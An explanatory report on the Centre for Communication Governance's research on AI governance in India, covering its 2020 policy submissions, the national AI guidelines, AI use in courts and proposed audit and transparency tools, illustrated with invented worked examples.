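# The Centre for Communication Governance's Research on AI Governance

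## The Centre and the Indian policy debate it writes for

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) is a research centre at National Law University Delhi that studies information technology law and policy. Founded in 2013, it wrote in its early years mostly about free speech online, privacy, cybersecurity and the legal duties of internet companies. Since 2020 it has also written about how India should govern artificial intelligence. Much of its early AI work consisted of policy submissions, which are written responses to government consultations, so the subjects and timing of that work depended on what the government was consulting on and when.

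### The Centre's people, money and output

National Law University Delhi set up CCG so that Indian law schools would take a larger part in making information policy, according to the university's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*. CCG's Technology and Society team works on human rights and emerging technology, and its Technology and National Security team works on cybersecurity and cyber conflict. CCG divides its work into research, policy input and "capacity building", which mostly means training, according to *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a press release from the Global Network Initiative. The Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, is CCG's main partner on AI.

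National Law University Delhi credits CCG, its own centre, with some concrete results outside AI. It says India's telecom regulator used language from a CCG submission in its rules on differential pricing, part of the dispute over net neutrality. It also says lawyers in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* gave the Supreme Court a CCG report and relied on it heavily. In that case, the court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act on free speech grounds. These are the university's own claims, but they are specific enough to check. It makes no such claim for CCG's AI submissions, but its lists end in 2020, when those submissions were only months old.

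Jhalak Kakkar, the executive director, leads the research. She spent six years at PRS Legislative Research, which briefs Indian legislators, and later studied AI governance as a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School, according to her CCG profile, *Jhalak M. Kakkar*. She has sat on expert groups of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. She has also taught judges about AI and the rule of law in a UNESCO online course, a fair example of what CCG means by capacity building. Shashank Mohan, the associate director, works on data justice, platform accountability and the effects of emerging technologies on society, according to his Tech Policy Press profile, *Shashank Mohan*.

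CCG's funders have included the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads Indian AI policy, along with the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Omidyar Network and the UN Development Programme. The MacArthur Foundation's *National Law University, Delhi, Centre for Communication Governance* records grants in 2014 and 2016, the second for work on internet governance, free speech, privacy and security.

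CCG has taken money from a ministry whose policies it comments on. There is little sign that this softened its advice in 2020, when it asked for a higher regulatory threshold for government use of AI. The influence of corporate support on its recent work is harder to judge. Google, Amazon and Airbnb appear among the sponsors and community partners of its project on participation in AI governance, and Kakkar sits on the Global Network Initiative's board as an alternate member for academia. A call for wider participation would burden a company much less than a call for binding duties, so the lack of conflict with these companies over the project is weak evidence of CCG's independence.

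CCG's main AI outputs, in order:

- Policy submissions, 2020. CCG first sent comments to NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, on its draft principles for responsible AI. It then answered the Department of Telecommunications, which had proposed a layered national framework for AI systems called the Indian AI Stack. Kakkar and Singh, in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, reused much of the first response and added material on the Stack.
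- Policy submission, after those two. Kakkar and Singh drew on both texts for a response on privacy in the digital age.
- Podcast, 22 May 2025. In CCG's *Exploring India's AI Ambitions and the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2025), Kakkar and Mohan interviewed Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who then ran the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme.
- Report, 6 November 2025. CCG's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* is a study of AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test AI systems or research their risks. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, paid for the wider project. About 100 people attended the launch in Delhi, as CCG's *Operationalising AI Safety* (2025) records.
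- Podcast, before the February 2026 summit. For CCG's *Window of Opportunity*, Kakkar spoke to Martin Tisné, who chairs the organisation Current AI, about public interest AI and accountability.
- Discussion summary, early 2026. CCG's *Insights Document* collects points from eight months of meetings that CCG and the Global Network Initiative held on four continents under the name Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI).
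- Conference, 17 February 2026. The same two partners held three panels and eight workshops in Delhi on the eve of the India AI Impact Summit, an intergovernmental meeting.
- Briefing note, March 2026. CCG and the Global Network Initiative commissioned Sengupta (2026), *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, for MAP-AI. A notice in it warns readers not to take its analysis as the view of either organisation.

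CCG has also partnered with other groups on their events. It was one of several partners in the roundtable that led to IT for Change's issue brief *AI Governance from the South*.

How far these documents represent CCG's own views depends on their form. In a submission, CCG takes a position on a government text and proposes an alternative. The *Insights Document* reports what emerged from a series of meetings, so a participant's remark in it is not a CCG recommendation. In the podcasts, speakers give their personal opinions. The 2020 submissions and the 2025 report are the best evidence of CCG's own views on AI regulation.

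### Accountability, transparency and impact assessment

These words turn up in nearly every Indian document on AI, often without a definition.

Accountability means arrangements that make someone answerable for an AI system's effects and give affected people a remedy. If a welfare department's software wrongly drops a family from a benefit list, for example, there is accountability when the family can complain to an official who must examine the case and can restore the payment. The family has no such remedy if the department blames the vendor and the vendor blames the data. NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) traced the problem to the many decisions, made at different stages of a system's life, that contribute to any one result. This makes it hard to assign the harm to a particular person or firm, and developers who expect no consequences have less reason to be careful.

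Transparency means disclosing what an AI system is for, how its developers tested it and how it reaches its outputs. A hospital buying a tool that looks for cancer in scans would want to know which patients the developer tested it on, and its doctors would want to see which part of an image produced a given result. Accuracy figures alone are not enough because, as NITI Aayog pointed out, a system can learn a spurious pattern in its data, score well in tests and then make serious errors in use.

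An impact assessment is a structured review of the harm an AI system may do, carried out before deployment and repeated during use. An employer planning to screen job applications with software could compare its error rates for women and men before using it, and repeat the comparison every few months. The think tank NITI Aayog cited a real case, Amazon's recruiting tool, which the company scrapped after it turned out to be biased against women. NITI Aayog's self-assessment guide for developers includes a check of error rates across population groups before release and continued tracking afterwards.

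An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. A department might publish excellent test results and still leave the family in the first example with nobody to complain to.

### From principles to a possible law

NITI Aayog prepared its first draft for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020 and took comments until 20 August. The draft covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. NITI Aayog proposed seven principles: safety and reliability, equality, inclusion and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the reinforcement of positive human values. It drew these from the Constitution, international standards and cases of harm.

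The drafters found that legal protection "largely exists, but needs to adapt". India had no rules specific to AI, but it had sectoral rules, such as those on medical devices, and general statutes on consumer protection, information technology and the right to information. For instance, a company could already be held liable for a harmful product under consumer law, but nobody had worked out how to divide responsibility for an AI system. The drafters also thought that some uses of AI might need their own rules, such as administrative decisions by the state, which officials would have to be able to explain. CCG took that point considerably further in its response.

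A second draft dealt with enforcement, and NITI Aayog took comments on it until 15 January 2021. It proposed an oversight body, as Deccan Herald reported in *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI*, and ethics committees that would be accountable for whether an AI project followed the principles during procurement, development and operation. NITI Aayog finalised the principles in *Responsible AI #AIForAll* (2021). The World Economic Forum was "knowledge partner" for the document, which thanks Microsoft in its acknowledgements for enabling the legal input.

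MeitY made the next attempt. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, another Indian research group, which submitted comments, the ministry formed a subcommittee on 9 November 2023 to look for gaps in the existing framework. The subcommittee's report came out on 6 January 2025. It recommended a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries and regulators would coordinate their handling of AI. Public consultation closed on 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal.

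MeitY then appointed a new drafting committee in July 2025, which wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A note by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025), dates from 13 November, a week after CCG launched its report on safety institutes. The fullest official summary is *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, released just before the February summit.

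The committee concluded, much as NITI Aayog had five years earlier, that current laws can deal with many AI risks, though the government should urgently review them for gaps. The principles changed more. There are again seven, now called *sutras*, and one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", has no counterpart in the 2020 list. It gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. Privacy, which shared a principle with security in 2020, no longer has one, possibly because India passed a data protection statute in 2023.

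On accountability the committee was frank. It accepted that voluntary frameworks lack legal force, that liability among developers, deployers and users is unclear, and that people often have no effective way to complain. Its recommendations included mandatory complaint mechanisms and mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. But a committee cannot make anything mandatory by recommending it. Some ministry or regulator has to write the rule, and the action plan gave no sign of hurry about legislation:

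| Stage in the 2025 action plan | Legal steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Analyse gaps in regulation and suggest amendments | Set up a governance group and an expert committee; develop an Indian framework for assessing AI risk |
| Medium term | Amend laws where needed | Publish common standards; run a national database of AI incidents |
| Long term | Adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities | Keep the framework under review |

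In February 2026 the government amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to require online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. This created a binding duty quickly and without a new statute. But the duty covers only platforms and the content on them, so it does not help someone wrongly assessed by a hospital's or welfare department's software.

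The official position began to change in July 2026, eight months after the Guidelines came out. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and MeitY's top civil servant, said publicly that rules under existing laws had been adequate for India's initial concerns, but that "we may need to make a new law". Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported that Krishnan gave no timeframe. The action plan had listed new laws as a long-term item.

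Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, went further on 8 October by promising a consultation paper within a month as the basis for future regulation. He put safety first among its subjects and also named deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He said industry "has to take the primary responsibility". On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultation would begin in the coming weeks. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasted this with the government's position some months earlier that India did not yet need a law covering all sectors.

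The minister did not list stricter duties for the government's own use of AI among his subjects. On 8 October he discussed government AI as a procurement matter, saying departments would invite bids from a pre-approved panel of firms. This is a notable gap for CCG, which had asked in 2020 for tighter rules on government use, though a minister's remarks at a launch event are a poor guide to what a ministry will finally publish.

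The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December 2026, four weeks after the minister's deadline. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Only thirteen months earlier, the introduction to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* had said that "some experts speculate" AI might outperform people in scientific research and creative work within a decade. For now, the Guidelines and existing statutes remain the national framework, and CCG has no draft law to respond to.

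## Stricter rules for AI used by government and courts

In the AI Stack submission, CCG's 2020 response to the Department of Telecommunications, Kakkar and Singh asked for stricter rules on AI when the state uses it. They based this mainly on the state's constitutional duties.

### From biased data to a higher threshold

The argument starts with the existing records that AI systems learn from, which carry the discrimination of the society that produced them. Software trained on police files, for instance, learns whom officers arrested, which is not the same as who committed crimes. Kakkar and Singh also point out that marginalised communities have long been underrepresented in data collection, so a health or lending system may work worst for them.

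In its 2018 national strategy, NITI Aayog accepted that datasets contain bias and proposed to find it, measure its effects and reduce it. Kakkar and Singh rightly thought this missed the cause, since a dataset can be biased because it accurately records an unequal world. Suppose a state's records show few farm loans to women because few women held title to land. The data contain no error to correct, so someone has to make a policy decision about whether the software should keep reproducing the pattern.

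Kakkar and Singh answer the objection that human officials are biased too. They argue that the same bias does more damage inside an AI system, and that the legal and social controls on human behaviour do not restrain software in the same way. The first claim is convincing, because a prejudiced clerk affects only the files on one desk, while a ministry's software may decide cases in every district. The second is weaker, because an auditor can run thousands of test cases through software, which nobody can do with a clerk. However, this helps little unless the government gives the auditor access to the software.

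Article 14 of the Constitution guarantees equality before the law to citizens and non-citizens alike, and Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate by religion, race, sex, caste or place of birth. The Constitution also protects privacy and free speech. Kakkar and Singh read the equality guarantee as sometimes requiring the state to treat people in different situations differently. On that reading, a benefits system that requires every applicant to have a smartphone could be unlawful even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

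These duties bind the state, so there is a case for stricter rules on government AI even if it is technically no worse than a company's. Kakkar and Singh add that government systems can harm the rights of a broad cross-section of Indians. Another reason for stricter rules is that people cannot choose a different police force the way they can change banks.

Kakkar and Singh looked to Europe for a model. The European Commission was then considering whether to judge an AI system's risk by its sector and intended use. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of risk, with vending machines at the bottom, credit scoring at level four and lethal autonomous weapons at level five. Kakkar and Singh concluded that India should "at the very least" consider a higher regulatory threshold for government AI, especially where it directly affects fundamental rights. By this they meant closer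 scrutiny of a system's design and use. Their examples were welfare payments, policing and surveillance, and criminal sentencing.

Who uses an AI system is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A private lender's credit scoring sits near the top of the German scale, while a ministry's translation tool would presumably sit near the bottom. The qualification about fundamental rights deals with the translation tool, but the lender needs a separate rule. In making this case, Kakkar and Singh also do not say how high the threshold should be. For example, they give no error rate at which a welfare department should not use a system.

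### What the American evidence can support

Much of the evidence of harm in this part of the submission comes from the United States. On welfare, Kakkar and Singh cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* for the claim that automated decisions damaged the safety net and deepened discrimination against the poor. On sentencing, they cite the news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and describe the software as heavily biased against certain racial groups.

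The telecom department's discussion paper had also covered COMPAS, but it attributed the bias to the secrecy of proprietary software and recommended open algorithms. Open algorithms would help a defence lawyer challenge a score but would not remove a pattern that the software had learned from arrest records.

"Biased" can also mean several things here. In an invented example with two groups of 100 defendants, police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

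| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the software labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, later rearrested | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People never rearrested | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high risk | 20 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The developer can truthfully report that a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, even though a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get it. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both and also produce equal rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. A rule against biased scores therefore has to specify which error matters most, and Kakkar and Singh do not do this when they discuss COMPAS.

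The same mechanism very probably operates in India, where police records also depend on whom the police choose to stop and arrest. But the American findings don't establish how large the effect is in India, and because they concern race, they give no estimate of bias by caste or religion, which software might infer from a surname or an address. Kakkar and Singh warn that an AI system built in one country may be unsafe in another, and the same caution applies to evidence. The American cases are still a good reason to test a system on Indian data before any court or welfare office uses it.

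### Facial recognition under the Puttaswamy test

For policing, Kakkar and Singh used an Indian example, the National Crime Records Bureau's tender for a national facial recognition system. They wanted the government to consult the public before deploying such technology in public places, and to deploy it, if at all, only for a particular purpose in a specific context. Any use would also have to pass the test from *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, which lets the state intrude on privacy only with a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's separate opinion added procedural guarantees against abuse.

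Imagine a police force that wants cameras at a large railway station to compare every passing face with a list of wanted people.

Before a police force scans thousands of people who aren't suspects, it needs a law that permits the scanning. A tender or a budget line shows only that officials want the system. The force might rely on its general powers to investigate crime, but it is doubtful that those powers extend this far, and a legal challenge would probably begin with that question.

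The requirement of a legitimate aim is easier to meet. Arresting people wanted for violent crimes is plainly legitimate, as are most aims a police force would state publicly. The requirement is still useful because it holds the force to its stated purpose. If officers later used the cameras to identify protesters, the force would have to justify that aim separately.

Whether the scanning is proportionate depends on the numbers involved. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station each day, ten of them on the list. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others. That makes about 100 false alerts a day and nine correct ones, so more than 90% of alerts point to the wrong person. Kakkar and Singh summarise this part of the test as a "rational nexus" between the aim and the means. If it required only that, nine correct matches a day would probably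 be enough. A court that took "proportionate" seriously would also weigh the 100 people wrongly flagged and the scanning of everyone else, and ask whether ordinary police work could find the suspects. It might allow a week-long search for a few escaped murderers but reject a permanent list of petty offenders.

Justice Kaul's safeguards could include a senior officer's approval for each name on the list, a human comparison of the images before police stop anyone, and quick deletion of faces that match nobody. Kakkar and Singh treat his requirement for safeguards as part of the test, though a police force might argue that it is not binding because it comes from one judge's opinion.

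The force fails the first step of the privacy test if it has only a tender, but it might pass with a specific statute, a short list and real safeguards. A system that passed but misidentified women more often than men would still raise a problem under Articles 14 and 15. Kakkar and Singh cite *Bridges*, an English case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, on this kind of equality concern.

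A court usually applies the Puttaswamy test after someone sues, and people rarely sue over a scan they do not know about. This is the best argument for CCG's higher threshold, which would require scrutiny before cameras are installed.

### How Indian courts already use AI

In 2020, CCG used sentencing as its example of AI in the courts, but Indian judges have mostly adopted AI for more routine work. The most detailed account of this use is *AI For Justice* (2026), which the UN Development Programme commissioned from DAKSH, a judicial reform group, and Digital Futures Lab, a research studio. The conclusions are those of DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, and CCG's part was small. Sukriti, a CCG staff member, was one of a dozen reviewers, and Mohan was one of the interviewees.

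DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026) visited courts and interviewed judges, court staff, vendors and researchers. They found that translation and transcription were the most visible uses of AI. Adalat AI, a transcription and translation tool from a non-profit of the same name, was in courts across nine states by December 2025, and the Kerala High Court had ordered every court in the state to use it to record witness testimony. Litigants often could not tell when a court was using AI for other work, such as summaries or legal research.

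Some employees use AI without their employer's knowledge or permission, which is called "shadow AI." One judicial officer bought an AI tool with money from the "computer equipment" budget. A civil judge in Bengaluru cited two Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and a lawyer on appeal suggested that AI was the cause. These cases show that the problem exists in India, but not how common it is. The one large figure in the study, that 44% of judicial operators had used AI for work, comes from a global UNESCO survey in 2024.

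Official adoption was often loosely managed as well. Courts called almost anything short of full deployment a "pilot", and some pilots ran for months with no end date or measure of success. When courts followed a formal process, they focused on data security. The Supreme Court's 2023 tender for transcription software restricted data sharing and required human oversight, but did not require vendors to show that their training data was free from bias.

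DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab propose four assessments. Transcription of witness testimony shows what each could involve:

- Institutional readiness: whether the court has working microphones and staff with time to correct the transcript.
- Risk: what happens if the software mishears a child, or a witness who speaks a minority dialect.
- Technical: the vendor's error rates in each language, and whether it keeps the recordings to train other products.
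- Ongoing: how often staff correct the transcripts after launch, and whether errors are rising.

The study took six months and tested the framework only internally, so the framework's value in a busy district court is unproven. The study also warns that a purely risk-based approach can overlook violations of rights. For example, a scheduling tool that gives priority to litigants of a certain age or profession may speed up cases while disadvantaging everyone else.

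Their findings expose a gap in the 2020 argument. Kakkar and Singh wanted a higher threshold especially where AI directly affects fundamental rights. A transcription tool does not obviously do that, yet one wrong word in the transcript of a witness's testimony could help to convict someone. A regulator would therefore need to look at what the court later does with the output, rather than rely on whether the tool is labelled "transcription" or "sentencing".

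### The Supreme Court's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to all Indian courts, and to tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. The court's AI Committee published the draft on 3 June 2026 and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, a body of lawyers who practise at the court, urged caution in deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The regulations were still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) wrote about them.

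Once the text is finalised, the Chief Justice of India would choose when it takes effect in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would choose the dates for that court and the courts below it. Litigants in one state could therefore have protections that litigants in another lack.

| Use of AI | What a court could do under the draft |
|---|---|
| Transcription, translation, legal research | Use it with prior written approval and human checks |
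| Advice on a judgment or sentence | Treat it as advice only, with independent evaluation by a judge |
| Scores for bail, flight risk, reoffending or a witness's credibility | Never use it |
| Opaque systems that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty | Never use it |

The Supreme Court's draft regulations let a judge consider AI advice in sentencing, although The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) described AI in sentencing as strictly forbidden. The draft also bans any prediction of an accused person's future conduct, so the advice could cover little beyond matters such as sentences in similar cases.

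The draft's ban on risk scores, which no authority could relax, covers COMPAS. The ban is stricter than CCG's 2020 position, since Kakkar and Singh asked only for closer scrutiny of such tools. The overlap is not evidence that CCG influenced the draft, because COMPAS was already notorious and the telecom department had raised it before CCG replied.

The draft encourages less dangerous uses of AI. Courts would have to look for opportunities to use it, with a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone refusing a tool would have to give written reasons. The draft also includes the "Innovation over Restraint" principle from the 2025 Guidelines. CCG wanted public bodies to be more cautious than others, but this presumption puts pressure on officials who have doubts. There is still a serious argument for it, because nearly 55 million cases were pending in India's district and High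 Courts in December 2025, and long waits for judgment also harm people.

Even with the presumption, the responsible judges would need an impact assessment before approving a system. The assessment would have to cover at least the system's training data, the risks of bias and error, security and ways to remedy harm, which is close to what CCG wanted from closer scrutiny. It would not have to cover the court's own readiness, which DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab put first.

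Under the draft, an official could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming the software, even if it had invented a precedent. But the same regulation would let the official skip verifying AI output by recording a reason in writing. This exception is surprising after the Bengaluru case, and the final version would be better without it.

### The plea for rules on the rest of government

The court regulations would not govern a police force's cameras or a welfare department's eligibility software. The advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami filed a Supreme Court petition covering such systems, which asked for binding guidelines, human oversight of high-risk government AI and a new law. He also wanted the government to publish, within six weeks, impact assessments and independent bias audits of existing systems in welfare, predictive policing, facial recognition and content moderation.

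At the hearing on 13 August 2026, Goswami made a narrower request, that the central government disclose every high-risk system its ministries and agencies used or planned to use. The bench replied, "We are not experts," and said the issue was highly technical and "in policy domain", according to The Pioneer's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026). The judges closed the case and asked the authorities to consider his suggestions. *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026) accurately describes this as declining to entertain the plea, but the judges expressed no opinion on the merits, so the order does not mean that the government's systems are lawful.

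Goswami's requests went further than CCG's had in 2020, though both wanted scrutiny of much the same government uses of AI. The order gave neither a binding rule. It may still have been consistent with the court's own draft, since judges have clearer authority over how courts work than over how ministries buy software.

Someone misidentified by a facial recognition system could still bring a case under *Puttaswamy*. On 30 November, two of the same judges turned away a petition about manipulation by social media and AI, again leaving policy to the government. They said *Puttaswamy* already supplied the relevant legal foundations on privacy, according to Roy in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*. But to rely on *Puttaswamy*, a person has to know that a system was involved, and the disclosure Goswami asked for in August would have made that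 easier to find out.

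## Tools for assessment, transparency and accountability

A stricter standard for government AI is of little use unless someone can check whether a system meets it, and most of the AI Stack submission is about how to check. Kakkar and Singh propose five principles and a set of practical tools, borrowed from sources that include air-crash investigation and Google. The tools are for companies as well as ministries, because the framework is meant to cover every product and service that uses AI.

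### Central principles and sector rules

By 2020, Indian financial regulators had started work on rules for AI. Kakkar and Singh saw a lot of value in this because sector regulators know their own field, but they worried that each regulator would set different rules. A firm selling the same fraud-detection software to banks and insurers might have to satisfy two definitions of bias. They also doubted that every regulator had the technical expertise to inspect AI systems, so they asked for a detailed central framework and technical help for the regulators.

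The five principles cover all of NITI Aayog's seven except the reinforcement of positive human values, but on their own they leave most regulatory choices open. Two regulators could endorse transparency, for example, while one requires companies to publish their test results and the other accepts a paragraph in an annual report. Sector laws would also need to change. Kakkar and Singh give the example of the Motor Vehicles Act of 1988, which legislators would have to amend to permit and regulate driverless cars.

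The telecom department had its own plan for consistency, a proposed Stack in which one layer, for security and governance, would have cut across all the others. The department also suggested certifying providers of critical AI services in sectors such as health and finance, and wanted central control of data, partly to reduce bias. Kakkar and Singh welcomed the attempt at a common structure but could not see how central control would make the data less biased. They had a point, since moving skewed records to one place does not correct them.

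Coverage is a better reason for a central framework than consistency. Banks and telecom companies have regulators that can write AI rules for them, but state welfare departments and most employers don't, so rules written only by sector would miss some of the uses of AI that worried CCG most.

### What each tool does

Kakkar and Singh argued that how closely people supervise a system should depend on its purpose and its effect on individuals. In a welfare office, an official would review every decision before it took effect, known as having a "human in the loop". A driverless car would need someone able to intervene in real time. For less sensitive systems, a person would review a decision only if a user challenged it. They also wanted a legal right to object to decisions made solely by software, perhaps in the data protection law.

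The safety assessment is for systems in sensitive settings. The developer, outside experts and regulators could share the work, assessing a system before release and then periodically if it keeps learning in use. Kakkar and Singh distinguish reliability, which means behaving as the designers intended, from safety, which means doing the job without harming people or the environment. Software designed to cancel benefits on weak evidence could be reliable and still harm people. For particularly sensitive sectors, they suggest copying India's rules on medical devices, which require a central authority to register a device before anyone sells it.

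The checklist for bias comes from Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. Depending on the risk, the organisation, an outside auditor or a regulator would fill it in, and the answers would indicate probable discrimination. One question is whether the system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, directly or through a proxy. Another is whether the algorithm or its training data puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If so, there is indirect discrimination on the face of it, and the organisation must point to a legitimate aim. Someone then has to judge that defence. The checklist also has a heading for other equity claims, but Kakkar and Singh give no sample question for it.

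Their example of the problem is software that learns to pick "good" employees partly by punctuality. If people from poorer suburbs have longer journeys and arrive late more often, the software may learn to reject applicants who live there. However, their explanation of the checklist mistakenly describes bias as "indirect" when a system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, which lawyers normally call direct discrimination. An Indian version would need to get this right, because the checklist includes the question of a legitimate aim only under indirect discrimination.

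Kakkar and Singh propose investigating AI incidents that involve significant breaches of privacy or security much as countries investigate aircraft accidents. Under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident investigates it to find the cause, without assigning blame. Investigators of AI incidents would produce reports that others can learn from. In the paper's summary, organisations share these reports with one another, but in the main text countries do. The difference matters because an Indian hospital would learn much more from another Indian hospital's failure than from an occasional report between governments.

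A model card is a short document that a developer issues with a trained model. It contains test results under different conditions and for different demographic groups, and describes the model's intended uses. Google had promoted the idea, and Kakkar and Singh thought similar labels could make AI in India much more transparent. They also wanted different explanations for different readers. Users would get a plain account of what a system does and why, while the experts certifying it would see its input data and design choices. At the time, the telecom department favoured open algorithms, while NITI Aayog thought that disclosing the algorithm solved nothing. Separate explanations are a sensible way to resolve this disagreement, since source code is useful to auditors but of little use to most members of the public.

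Kakkar and Singh propose accountability measures for the whole life of a system: an audit before deployment, continuous monitoring during deployment and a way to complain afterwards. The audit has five stages and comes from a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues.

### An invented example: checking who qualifies for a pension

Suppose a state government pays a small pension to poor people over 65. To find recipients who are too well off to qualify, it buys software that the vendor has trained on past cancellations. The example and its figures are invented.

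Before deployment, the auditors first write down what the software is for and whom it could hurt. Losing a pension could leave someone without food, so they rate the system high-risk. They then list everyone involved, including the vendor, the pension office and the land registry that supplies some of the data. This list is useful later, when something goes wrong and they blame each other. Next they collect the documents and find that nearly all the past cancellations came from three urban districts.

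The auditors now test the software on 10,000 recipients whom inspectors have already visited. Of these, 9,000 qualify, and the software wrongly flags 270 of them (3%). The error rate is much higher in remote villages, where the software wrongly flags 120 of 1,000 qualifying pensioners (12%), compared with 150 of 8,000 elsewhere (about 2%). The software treats an untouched bank balance as a sign of wealth, but people who live a day's journey from a bank rarely withdraw money.

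Many of these villagers belong to Scheduled Tribes, so the checklist should lead the auditors to identify indirect discrimination. But the answers depend on the available data. If the pension records omit tribe and nobody thinks to compare villages with towns, the auditors could honestly answer that they know of no disadvantaged group.

The auditors also test extreme cases, such as a pensioner who shares a name with a rich landowner, and act as a hostile official who enters false land records to hurt a rival. In the last stage of the audit, the vendor removes bank balances from the model and the error rate in remote villages falls to 4%. The vendor puts this figure on the model card and states that the software is for choosing whom an officer should visit. A neighbouring state would learn from the card that the vendor had not tested the software on that state's records, but the pension office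 could still cancel payments without a visit.

During deployment, an officer has to check each case before the office stops a pension. In the first month, the software flags 40,000 people for 50 officers to check. Each officer gets 800 cases, or 40 per working day, which leaves 12 minutes per case even if the officer does nothing else. That is enough time to notice that two people share a name, but far too little to visit a village. Most officers will probably approve what the software suggests. The right to object to a purely automated decision may not help pensioners, since an officer has signed each one.

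Monitoring can catch a sudden change. If the state starts giving away free electricity and the software treats higher consumption as a sign of wealth, the number of flags will jump and the vendor's team can investigate. But if the team measures accuracy by how often officers agree with the software, every hasty approval will count as a success.

Once an AI system is deployed, Kakkar and Singh want organisations to tell people when they are interacting with it. This would not clearly cover, for example, a widow whose pension stops partly because of software, since she has dealt only with a bank. Elsewhere they also mention notifying people when an AI system makes a decision, which is what she would need. She could then use a guided complaint process, which they compare to filing a right-to-information request, the simple procedure Indians use to ask public bodies for records.

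Kakkar and Singh also suggest an AI ombudsperson, who would audit uses of AI that the public reported as unfair. That office might notice 300 similar complaints from the same hills and trace the cause, which an official handling one widow's file never would. Both ideas come from a European report, and India could adopt them. The shared incident investigation would probably not apply here, because nobody breached privacy or security. This limit is odd, given that their section on transparency discusses investigators of harmful outcomes in general.

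### Auditors, failed checks and general-purpose models

Kakkar and Singh allow for internal audits, external audits and audits by regulators, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. They do not name a regulator for a system like the pension software, or say who would pay an outside auditor. Raji and colleagues designed the five stages for internal audits, in which an organisation examines its own work. An outside auditor needs the power to demand documents that the vendor would rather not hand over. Kakkar and Singh suggest that the rules specify how long developers must keep records of their data and training methods, and which authorities may see them, with protection for trade secrets. This would probably help an outside auditor more than the five stages would.

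A larger gap is that Kakkar and Singh attach no penalty to a bad audit result and give nobody the power to stop a launch. The audit ends with a plan to reduce the risks, so the pension office could find the 12% error rate, write a plan to deal with it next year and go ahead. The comparison with medical devices suggests a remedy, since a device cannot go on sale if the authority refuses to register it. Extending that rule to welfare software would have made the rest of their tools much stronger.

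Model cards have lost more of their usefulness than the other tools. They suit a model with a single job, such as reading chest X-rays, because its developer can test it on the kind of patient it is for. Today, a vendor might build the pension system on another company's general-purpose language model, and that company's card will contain nothing about land records or remote villages. The vendor then adds instructions and documents that change how the model behaves. The other company may also replace the model a few months later, which would make even the vendor's own tests out of date.

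The pension office would therefore need a card for the whole system, and new tests whenever the underlying model changed. Kakkar and Singh partly address this by also asking for disclosure of a deployed system's purpose, expected accuracy and limitations. The general-purpose model's card would still be worth reading, for instance to see how well it handles the state's main language.

### Whether existing law is enough

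Someone can accept everything in the pension example and still see no need for an AI framework, because existing law already applies to AI. Discrimination is unlawful whether an official or a program does it, and a car that hits someone because its sensors failed is a defective product. Government drafters took roughly this view in 2020 and again in 2025. A separate framework would also lead to disputes about what counts as AI. Kakkar and Singh concede that a definition would have to be specific enough to apply and flexible enough to remain useful as technology changes, and such a definition is hard to write.

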